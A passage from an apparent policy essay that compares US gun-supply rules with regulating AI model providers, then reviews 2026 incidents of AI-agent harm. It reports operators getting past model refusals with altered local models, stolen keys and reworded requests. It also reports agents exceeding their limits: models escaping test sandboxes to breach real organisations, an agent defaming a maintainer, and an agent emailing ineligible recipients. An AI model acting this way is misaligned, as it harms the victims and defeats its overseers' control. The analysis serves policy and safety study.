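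The retail share also varies with the crime. Among prisoners serving time for homicide, 43.5 per cent had a gun during the offence and 5.9 per cent had one from a retail source, or about one in seven of those who were armed. For robbery the share was about one in 24. Dealers therefore had a chance to stop a larger share of armed killers than of armed robbers, though a small minority of both. About four in five armed prisoners said they had not obtained the gun to use it in that crime, so a check at the point of sale would have had to stop them before they had any plan to use it that way.

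### What the Brady Act changed

The Act's introduction made a good natural experiment because 32 states had to bring in background checks and a five-day waiting period in February 1994, while the other 18 and the District of Columbia already had equivalent checks. Ludwig and Cook, in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (2000), compared how death rates changed in the two groups between 1990–93 and 1994–97. They adjusted for age, race, income, poverty, urban living and alcohol consumption. They concentrated on victims aged 21 and over, partly because trends in gun homicides of younger people already differed between the two groups before the Act.

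Homicide did not fall detectably more in the states that had to change their rules than in those that did not. In one version of the model, the estimated effect of the Act on the adult gun homicide rate ranges from a 14 per cent reduction to a 13 per cent increase. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one, unless it reached both groups of states.

That exception is a real possibility, because traffickers often buy guns in states with lenient laws and sell them in states with strict ones. If the Act cut this traffic, homicides would have fallen in the comparison states as well, and the method would not have detected it. Ludwig and Cook say they cannot rule this out.

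Ludwig and Cook also had reason to expect little effect. Researchers in California had followed people whom a check had stopped from buying a handgun. Ludwig and Cook applied those results to the 44,000 people refused in the 32 states in 1996 and predicted eight fewer homicides. Most people who fail a check were not going to kill anyone, and those who were could turn to the secondary market, the economists' term for all transfers that don't involve a licensed dealer. This market, which Ludwig and Cook call "an enormous loophole", accounted for about 40 per cent of the country's 10 million or so annual gun transfers and supplied most of the guns that juveniles and criminals obtained.

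The exception was gun suicide among people aged 55 and over, which fell by 0.92 per 100,000 relative to the comparison states, or about 6 per cent. It fell only in the states where the waiting period had changed as well as the background check. Older people have a higher suicide rate than other adults and are less likely to own a gun already, so more of those at risk would have had to buy one from a shop and wait for it. Suicides by other means seemed to rise a little, and the drop in all suicides in this age group was too small to distinguish from chance. Instant checks replaced the federal waiting period in 1998.

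A delay can deter someone who goes to a regulated seller and might reconsider, but it has much less effect on someone with a plan and a second supplier. A pause before a model provider opens a new account would presumably have the same limits, and the individual with the false invoices would either wait or download a model instead.

### A thousand dealers

Few criminals buy guns directly from dealers, but dealers can still affect what criminals can buy. ATF's *Following the Gun* (2000) notes that virtually every crime gun in the United States starts as a legal gun, with a serial number and paperwork, whereas illegal drugs start in hidden factories or with smugglers. When police recover a gun, ATF can use the serial number to trace it from the manufacturer through the wholesaler to the dealer and the first buyer.

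These traces were concentrated in a small number of shops. In 1998 there were about 83,000 active retail dealers and pawnbrokers, and 86 per cent of them had no gun traced to them that year. About 1,020 dealers, or 1.2 per cent, had ten or more, and they accounted for 57 per cent of all traces to active dealers. An agency could inspect a thousand shops even though it could never inspect every private seller.

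The figure has been quoted in gun debates ever since, but it needs two caveats. First, as ATF stresses, a trace does not prove wrongdoing, because an honest dealer may have sold to someone who was later burgled. Second, shops that sell more guns will also have more traces. *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that a tenth of the state's dealers accounted for 95 per cent of crime guns, but the concentration was much weaker after adjusting for sales. Sales volume does not explain all the differences between dealers, though. In *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, a study of Californian sales from 1996 to 2021, a handgun was more likely to be recovered in a crime if a larger share of the dealer's sales in the previous year had become crime guns. The risk was also higher at dealers where more customers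 failed the background check.

Very few of these dealers need to be corrupt. ATF reviewed its trafficking investigations involving young people between July 1996 and December 1998. Half involved straw purchasers, people who pass the check and buy for someone else. A fifth involved guns stolen from dealers, and only 6 per cent involved a dealer who was trafficking. Another ATF report found that only about 12 per cent of traced crime guns were held by the person who had bought them from a dealer. A careful dealer can refuse a suspicious customer and lock up the stock, so a rule on dealers can affect guns that criminals get elsewhere.

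In Milwaukee, one shop had a large effect on the supply of new guns to criminals. Before May 1999, it had sold more than half of the guns that city police recovered from criminals soon after retail sale. On 9 May the local newspaper reported that the shop led the country in crime guns. The next day the shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns, the type popular with criminals. The number of its recently sold guns that police recovered in crimes fell by 73 per cent, and the flow of all new guns to the city's criminals fell by 44 per cent, although no law had been passed and no trafficker identified.

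A later estimate for the same store is lower. During the 14 months in which the store did not sell cheap handguns, its sales to criminals and to people who passed guns to them fell by 68 per cent, but other dealers' sales to such buyers rose by 43 per cent. If the store had been supplying 55 of every 100 new crime guns, its change of policy would have removed about 37 and the other dealers would have put back about 19. The net fall would be 18 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in the earlier estimate. Other dealers' sales would have offset about half of the reduction, but the rest lasted as long as the policy did.

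The pressure on the Milwaukee store came from publicity, and Congress removed much of it in 2003 when it shielded dealers from the release of trace data and gave them other protections. The number of the store's guns that reached criminals within a year of sale then roughly tripled. Other things may have changed at the store in those years, but the timing suggests that a visible firm behaves better when the public can see the results.

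ATF's powers over dealers were weak when it published its figures. It could inspect a shop without a warrant only once a year, and with one narrow exception it could not fine a dealer or suspend a licence. It had to choose between giving a warning and revoking the licence, a hard choice when many violations are clerical errors. In a random sample from 1998, inspectors found violations, many of them minor, at 30 per cent of retail gun dealers and 45 per cent of pawnbrokers.

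### Extending checks to private sales

If buyers can avoid background checks through private sales, states can require checks on those sales too. Several did so between 2013 and 2018, usually by having the seller and buyer meet at a licensed dealer, who runs the check.

A law requiring background checks on private gun sales can reduce violence only if people obey it, and if they do, the number of checks should rise. In *Comprehensive background check policy and firearm background checks in three US states* (2018), Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues looked for this rise in Delaware, Washington and Colorado by comparing each state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same trend before the law. Checks in Delaware rose by 25 per cent for handguns and 34 per cent for rifles and shotguns, but Washington and Colorado had no overall increase. According to Medical Xpress' *Noncompliance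 thwarts comprehensive background check policy for private-party sales* (2018), gun-rights groups and gun show organisers in Washington had rallied people not to comply, and some sheriffs and retailers in Colorado reportedly refused to enforce the law or process the checks.

Castillo-Carniglia, Webster and Wintemute (2019) had two more years of data in *Effect on background checks of newly-enacted comprehensive background check policies* and still found no clear change in Washington. In Oregon, checks rose by 18 per cent, which was on the edge of statistical significance. Private-sale checks in Washington grew from 1.3 per cent of all checks in the first year to 4.8 per cent in the last, perhaps because sellers were slowly getting used to the law. That share is still very small, given that perhaps a third of guns change hands without a dealer.

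Studies disagree on whether background checks on private gun sales reduce violence. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) rated the evidence that these checks reduce homicides as moderate, its second-highest grade. Studies that follow many states at once have tended to find a reduction, while studies of single states mostly have not. Charbonneau and colleagues examined gun robberies and gun assaults in Colorado, Delaware, Oregon, Vermont and Washington, because these crimes are more common than homicides and an effect should be easier to detect. They also tracked knife assaults and robberies without guns, which the laws should not affect. They found no clear change in any of the four types of crime.

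But their estimates are imprecise. For gun robberies, the margin of error includes a fall of 9.7 per 100,000 people. The average rate was about 30, judging by the study's measures of fit, so the laws could have prevented almost a third of gun robberies without the method detecting it, or they could have had no effect. Charbonneau and colleagues point out that the laws apply to fewer than half of transfers and do not affect guns that people already own.

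Opponents can say that the laws add a chore for honest owners while criminals carry on as before. Supporters can answer that nobody has properly tested a private-sale rule that sellers follow and sheriffs enforce. That answer is plausible, since background checks barely rose in two of the states. The same finding is a warning to anyone designing a rule for AI operators, because extending a duty to small operators does not extend coverage in practice if they ignore it and local officials decline to enforce it.

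### Permits to purchase

Some states put the duty on the buyer instead. Under a permit-to-purchase law, anyone who wants a handgun first applies to a law enforcement agency, which runs a background check and may require safety training. The buyer can then show the permit to any seller, licensed or not.

The results for permits look better than those for checks at the point of sale. A study by Michael Siegel of Tufts University followed 12 states that adopted universal checks without permits and seven that adopted permits between 1976 and 2022. According to TheGunMag, a gun-rights magazine, gun homicide rates changed only slightly in the first group and fell by between 2 and 32 per cent in the permit states. Charbonneau and colleagues report that other researchers found gun homicides falling after states introduced permits and rising after states repealed them. That pattern is harder to attribute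 to a state's other policies than a fall alone, because those policies would have had to change at the same time as the permit law in both cases.

The evidence still comes from a handful of states, and nobody knows which part of the process is responsible for the effect. It could be the more thorough check, the delay, the training, or straw purchasers' reluctance to go to a police station.

Gun-rights advocates object that permits turn a constitutional right into a privilege granted by the government, and TheGunMag presents this as the main objection to Siegel's proposals. Because the objection is one of principle, evidence that permits work does not settle it. Siegel suggests a trade in which every state adopts permits and recognises those of other states, so that a permit holder could legally bring a gun into another state (Medical Xpress' *Analysis suggests gun permits may be more effective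 than background checks alone* (2024)).

A gun buyer's permit resembles proof of identity that an AI customer could show to any provider, host or supplier of dangerous materials. This proof would close the gap between strict and lax sellers if they all asked for it, but the check would not apply to someone who copies a model from a friend's computer, because no seller is involved.

### Ghost guns

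American gun buyers did something similar. Federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use without a licence. For years companies sold kits containing gun parts and an almost finished frame, the part that the law treats as the gun. Because the frame was unfinished, sellers treated the whole kit as parts and sold it without a serial number or a background check. The buyer drilled a few holes and had a working pistol that police could not trace, so these weapons became known as ghost guns.

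Police reported about 1,600 privately made "ghost guns" to ATF in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to figures later cited by the Supreme Court. Part of this rise may reflect police learning to recognise and report them. *The Supply Side of Violence*, a report by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, cites ATF data showing 92,702 ghost guns between 2017 and 2023, or 4 per cent of all the crime guns that police recovered and traced. The other 96 per cent had passed through a dealer at some point.

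These numbers put some limit on displacement. Even if everyone with a ghost gun would otherwise have had to go through the regulated trade, that trade still supplied the great majority of crime guns. But that is an average over seven years, and ghost gun numbers grew quickly once a convenient product existed. Dealer checks had given people a reason to avoid the regulated trade for two decades before kits became common in crime, but large numbers avoided it only once that became easy.

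The supply was also concentrated. One company in Nevada, Polymer80, made most of the ghost guns whose maker police could identify. ATF therefore had a major supplier to regulate, and in 2022 it issued a rule that treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. Sellers of such kits must have a licence, put a serial number on the frame and run a background check on the buyer. Manufacturers and gun owners sued, arguing that Congress had given ATF power over guns but not parts. In March 2025 the Supreme Court rejected that challenge by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. It held that the law covers at least some kits, using one of Polymer80's as its main example, and left harder cases about less complete products for later.

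Regulators can thus bring unregulated supply back within reach if it depends on a company. It is much less certain whether the rule reduced crime. The rule took effect in August 2022, so the trace data up to 2023 include little more than a year under it, and kits people had already bought were still in circulation.

A person with a 3D printer doesn't need a kit seller either. They download a design, print the frame and add metal parts, which federal law mostly does not treat as guns. ATF counts printed guns and kit guns together as privately made firearms, so a shift from kits to printers would not be visible in the total, which could fall even if printed guns became more common. Printed guns are the closest parallel to open-weight models because the key component of each is a downloadable file. Most designs still require ammunition and some metal parts, much as an agent running on a downloaded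 model still needs an email account or a bank.

### How far guns resemble models

The average time between a gun's first retail sale and its recovery by police is over nine years, according to ATF data cited by Hunting Retailer, a trade publication. Even a perfect rule on new sales would therefore leave criminals with a large stock of old guns. The same article describes a survey of inmates in Chicago about how long ago they had got their guns. It concluded that better enforcement of the laws on gun transactions could have a quick effect. Although the gun may be old, the offender often got it recently, in a transaction that police can try to disrupt.

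Published models last even longer than guns, and once an operator has a copy, there is no last transaction to disrupt. A nine-year-old pistol is about as deadly as a new one, but an old model falls behind the defences that newer models help to build. Rules on the latest models are therefore more useful where attackers need to keep up with defenders, as in cyber security, than against false invoices, which an old model can write well.

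The bigger difference is that models can be copied. A trafficker who wants a hundred guns has to buy or steal a hundred, and each purchase is another chance for a dealer to notice. The Milwaukee store could reduce the supply of new guns by selling fewer of one type. But one download of a model can supply any number of people, so restricting downloads from one website achieves almost nothing after the first day. Companies that run models on their own servers are a much better match for the dealer rules, because their customers have to come back for every request.

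Gun violence also does grave harm through many separate incidents, so preventing some of them reduces the total. Firearm injuries killed 48,830 Americans in 2021, and about 43 per cent of those deaths were homicides. A policy that prevented a tenth of the homicides would save some 2,100 lives a year even though most killers would still be armed, which is a strong reason to accept an imperfect rule. Stopping some attempts to engineer an epidemic would not reduce the harm in the same proportional way, because a single success is enough to cause one.

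Police can read the serial number on a recovered gun unless someone has filed it off. In 1999, ATF could identify the first dealer in about 60 per cent of trace requests and the first buyer in about 40 per cent. Those traces are the evidence that a thousand shops accounted for more of the traced guns than the other 82,000. A false invoice has no such identifier, and its victim usually cannot tell whether an AI model wrote it, or which one.

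## Who has caused harm with AI agents, and whose models they used

Victims of hacking by AI agents often cannot name the model either. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know which model the agent ran on. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own, according to a timeline by the software developer Willison (2026). Most public evidence about harm from agents therefore comes from model companies that search their own records and from security companies that investigate break-ins. Nearly all of it concerns hacking, and very little covers unfair loan refusals or hiring decisions.

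### A lone operator whom the models refused

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes one person in Taiwan who ran twelve agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. The targets included emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, and the theft of medical and personal data.

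Commercial models helped this operator build the system but refused every request to find or exploit a weakness. Several responded with requests for proof that the work was legal, and refused when the operator provided none. Chinese open-weight models refused too. The operator then switched to models on local machines, using versions altered to remove refusals. These were less effective, short of computing power and prone to mistakes. The operator had also told the agents not to ask anyone questions. The agents skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task.

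This is unusually clear evidence of displacement to local models, and it is partly encouraging. The operator in Taiwan lost capability by moving, which made the agents less harmful than they might have been. Displacement may therefore reduce the harm criminals do, even though it may increase the harm done by honest but careless businesses that lose a vendor's safeguards. But the breaches still happened, and the gap in capability will shrink as local models catch up with today's best ones.

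The commercial providers had a chance to stop this operator only while their models were being used to build the system, before the attacks moved to local models. Closing the account would have ended their help with building it, whereas a refusal blocks only one request. Acronis adds that nobody knows how the models would have responded to a forged letter of authorisation. The company sells security products and so benefits from alarming findings, but its report also describes at length how badly the agents performed.

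### A hundred companies for $5,000

A hacker using commercial models did more damage. Forlini describes a campaign that began on 25 September 2026, in which one person's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks. They got into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The hacker paid about $5,000 for DeepSeek and Claude usage, or about $50 per company breached.

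Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic or a cloud company that offers it could have shut down the hacker's account. How much that would have helped depends on how much of the work Claude did. The hacker could have carried on with DeepSeek alone, possibly through a host that American regulators can't reach.

Higher costs would probably not have stopped this attack, though they can ruin a spammer. If AI had cost ten times as much, this hacker would have paid $500 per breach, still very little compared with what stolen data can fetch. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single victim's data.

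### Attacks without a human in the loop

In November 2026 Google reported that it had for the first time seen attackers use AI to find and exploit software flaws with no human involved. The evidence came from a server the operator had left exposed (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The system on it could use several frontier models as well as local ones. Its targets seem to have included French media, entertainment and education websites.

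The companies behind the frontier models could have cut off this system's access to them. But when an operator uses several models, each supplier sees only some of the requests, and no supplier sees what the local models do. Google also found that such systems currently sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them easier for victims' security staff to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier.

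Google counted 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The rise is consistent with growing use of agents, but the count does not separate criminals from governments, or attackers who used AI from those who did not.

An earlier case reported by Google shows a limit of identity checks by cloud hosts. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used agents built around an AI coding chatbot to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours. The host's customer was the victim, so an identity check would have found a legitimate organisation.

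### Attackers with somebody else's account

Anthropic's threat report covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators differ greatly in size:

| Operator | Organisations targeted | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records |
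| Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 | Student data from a company and citizens' records from a government agency |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal | One AI vendor, then about 30 AI companies in four days | The vendor's access keys, but not the unreleased Claude model they wanted |

The activist ran the whole month-long campaign on keys stolen from paying customers, whose ordinary traffic helped hide the activist's. A rule that made Anthropic verify its customers would have checked those customers rather than the activist. Anthropic could still catch someone using a stolen key by watching for suspicious behaviour, but the activist had time to enter at least 14 organisations.

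Anthropic says such keys most often come from legitimate customers who accidentally expose them in their software or public code. A duty to protect keys could leave criminals with fewer of them. The bank would probably follow it, but the shop might not know it had any keys to protect. Criminals also steal access directly from users. In October 2026 attackers broke into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of the users of OpenCode, an AI coding platform, and spent their money. Some lost as much as $1,700, Forlini reports.

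Some malicious operators are easier to find. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles. Hardly anyone seems to have read the articles. An inspector could visit that agency as easily as the shop. The Russian group is different because no regulator outside Russia can inspect a Russian intelligence service, whatever its size.

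The operator in Taiwan was refused help with every attempted attack, but Anthropic's report describes people who got Claude to carry out large parts of theirs. When Claude refused to help a pro-Russian propaganda operation name real people as militants, its operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. Neither report can show how often refusals work, because Acronis studied one person and Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which probably over-represent people who got past the safeguards.

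Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says additional safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to help with it. The safeguards may well explain the finding, but criminals may also have found the cheaper models good enough, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

### An attack tool that outlived its withdrawal

Attackers also rely on free software that connects a model to hacking tools. Developers often publish it so that companies can test their defences. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought one such program, CyberStrikeAI, in late September 2026 and withdrew it in November because attackers were using it. By then GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies, some of which are still online (The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026)).

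ThreatBook was a visible company that a regulator could have approached, but by the time ThreatBook acted, it could only stop improving the official version of the tool. To prevent misuse, a rule would have had to apply before publication, as with model weights, and it would also have inconvenienced the security teams that used the tool lawfully. Attackers also had alternatives. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a similar tool that attackers had been using since at least August against banks, government bodies and healthcare organisations.

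These tools still need a model, so model companies keep some control over attackers who use hosted ones.

### A small firm that never wrote down its rules

Operators can also cause harm without meaning to. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated an asset manager in Hong Kong with 38 staff and a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month. Its agent had to email quarterly results to clients. Recipients had to be current clients, qualify as professional investors and have agreed to receive marketing. In the main test, 14 of the 415 people in the firm's database met all three conditions.

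The agent received one of two sets of instructions. One listed the three conditions in a sentence. The other said only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting, which is how a busy small firm might describe the job. A simulated manager then sent up to six messages complaining that the emails had reached too few people. The manager never told the agent to ignore a condition. In the most forceful message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day".

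The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were written down and in 13 of 15 when they were not. (The paper's abstract gives 2 of 15 for the runs with written conditions, which matches the result of a gentler test with three messages.) A gap this wide would occur by chance in only about 1 in 400 such experiments. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, at least 206 of whom were ineligible. The next two worst runs reached 115 and 72 people. In Hong Kong, marketing to people without their consent is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

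A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the emails, because each was accurate and polite. The error was in the choice of recipients. Rules that depend on human oversight can fail in such cases, because a manager can approve every message and still break the law. The model's supplier was no better placed to spot the error, since the requests would have looked like an ordinary mailing.

Voroshilov then added controls that limited which records the agent could retrieve, checked each email before it was sent and kept a log. Together with the written conditions, these controls prevented every unlawful email in 15 runs. In 13 of those runs, all 14 eligible people still received their emails. When the agent had only the log and the check before sending, it tried to email ineligible people between two and twelve times per run. The check stopped every attempt, but in two runs the agent emailed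 nobody. A vendor could build these controls into its product, but the firm would still have to specify who is eligible.

The experiment shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. Voroshilov invented the firm, wrote the manager's messages, scored the results alone and sells advice on AI governance. Almost all the runs used one DeepSeek model, and only two shortened runs tested the failure on an OpenAI model. Still, a single sentence made a difference, which strengthens the case for giving small firms simple instructions rather than larger fines.

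### An agent with an anonymous owner

In February 2026 a self-hosted AI agent running on OpenClaw submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. A maintainer rejected the change, and a blog post attacking the maintainer by name then appeared on the agent's website. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer reports that the operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment.

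The operator, whose account no one can verify, said they had given the agent little guidance and had not read the post before it went up. They had not tried to get round any model's safeguards. The agent's instructions included having strong opinions, not backing down and not being unpleasant. The operator left it running for six days after the attack. The maintainer puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed the attack and 5 per cent that a person wrote the post while posing as an AI.

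No model company was well placed to step in, because the operator had switched between several suppliers so that none saw everything the agent did. GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, could have suspended it without knowing who the operator was. An agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues propose would have given the maintainer someone to complain to, but only if GitHub had required agents to carry one. EU deployer duties would probably not have applied, because the agent was a personal project.

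### Models that escaped their tests

In 2026, large AI companies also accidentally broke into other organisations while testing how well their models could hack. OpenAI (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, then entered Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on four other services.

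Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open. The models mostly treated real targets as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer research model stopped. A third model, Mythos 5, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

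Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular (Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026)). Google says that Gemini stopped when it determined that the companies were real, that it did no damage, and that this was not a case of misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. The incident did not become public until September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026).

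In all of these cases, a visible company could have prevented the harm. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. A rule on testing would therefore have had a clear target, whereas duties on lenders and employers do not cover this internal use. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found that legal experts disagree about how the EU's powers apply to models still in testing. EU officials have also admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models interacted with the software-sharing service RubyGems.

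These accidents affected far fewer organisations than the $5,000 campaign, and nobody demanded a ransom. Small malicious operators have clearly done more harm, measured by the number of victims. But the OpenAI models escaped on their own from an environment built to contain them, which none of the criminals' agents had to do. The number of victims so far is a poor guide to how bad an accident with a much more capable model could be.

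### Whose incidents get counted

If public reports of misuse were counted by model supplier, Anthropic would probably rank near the top, partly because it looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. A company that never searches its records would have no incidents to report. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all of which used Claude because Anthropic cannot see other companies' customers.

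Attacks run on local models are easier to miss. Google learned of the automated system in its November report because the operator left a server exposed, and a more careful operator would not appear in anyone's figures. In the cases from Acronis, Forlini and Google, which do not depend on a model company's own records, the operators nearly always seem to have used a commercial model at some stage. This supports the case for having model companies police their customers, but the cases are few and all involve operators who got caught.

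Public databases do not solve the problem, because they mostly collect published reports. The OECD's incident monitor has at least two entries for the Hugging Face attack, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), so anyone adding up entries would count the attack more than once. The second entry's AI-generated summary describes breaches of four other platforms, while OpenAI describes access to single accounts on four services. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) covers the matplotlib case, but the report filed there is the maintainer's own blog post, so it is not independent confirmation.

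These records include almost no everyday harms, such as a shop's AI agent rejecting an applicant, because the people harmed don't hire investigators as a company does when it loses customer data.

### A better record of incidents

A more useful record would start with victims, because there are victims whichever model the attacker used. An agency could take a random sample of reported break-ins and send the times and network addresses to the main model companies and hosts. Each would search its own logs and report whether it found a match, without handing over anyone's messages.

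Suppose investigators find signs of an AI agent in 80 of 200 break-ins, and the companies match 60 of those to their customers. The other 20 probably involved local models or suppliers that did not take part, so the companies could have acted in at most 60 of the 80 attacks. If those 20 attacks caused half of the losses from the 80, the companies could have acted in attacks that caused only the other half. The record would therefore need to include the loss from each incident, the type of operator (large firm, small business, criminal or state) and whether the account was stolen. Investigators would have to identify the type of operator from evidence other than the attack's sophistication, which Anthropic warns no longer shows who is behind it.

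Model companies could also count how many users give up, rephrase the request or leave after a refusal, and investigators could look for the same people in later attacks. The best current evidence on what users do after a refusal comes from one operator in Taiwan. For unfair decisions and unlawful marketing, the sample would have to consist of employers and other businesses, and inspectors would check whom their agents rejected or contacted.

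No AI agent has yet caused a catastrophe, so there is no record of who causes them. The nearest substitute would be a record of serious failed attempts that shows how far each one got and what stopped it. If an attempt ended because a model refused to help, that would be evidence for rules on model companies. If someone carried on with a local model and failed only because a supplier refused to sell them the materials, that would be evidence for checks on suppliers. Such attempts are presumably rare, and a detailed public account could help the next person succeed, so the full record would have to stay with a body that can keep it secret.
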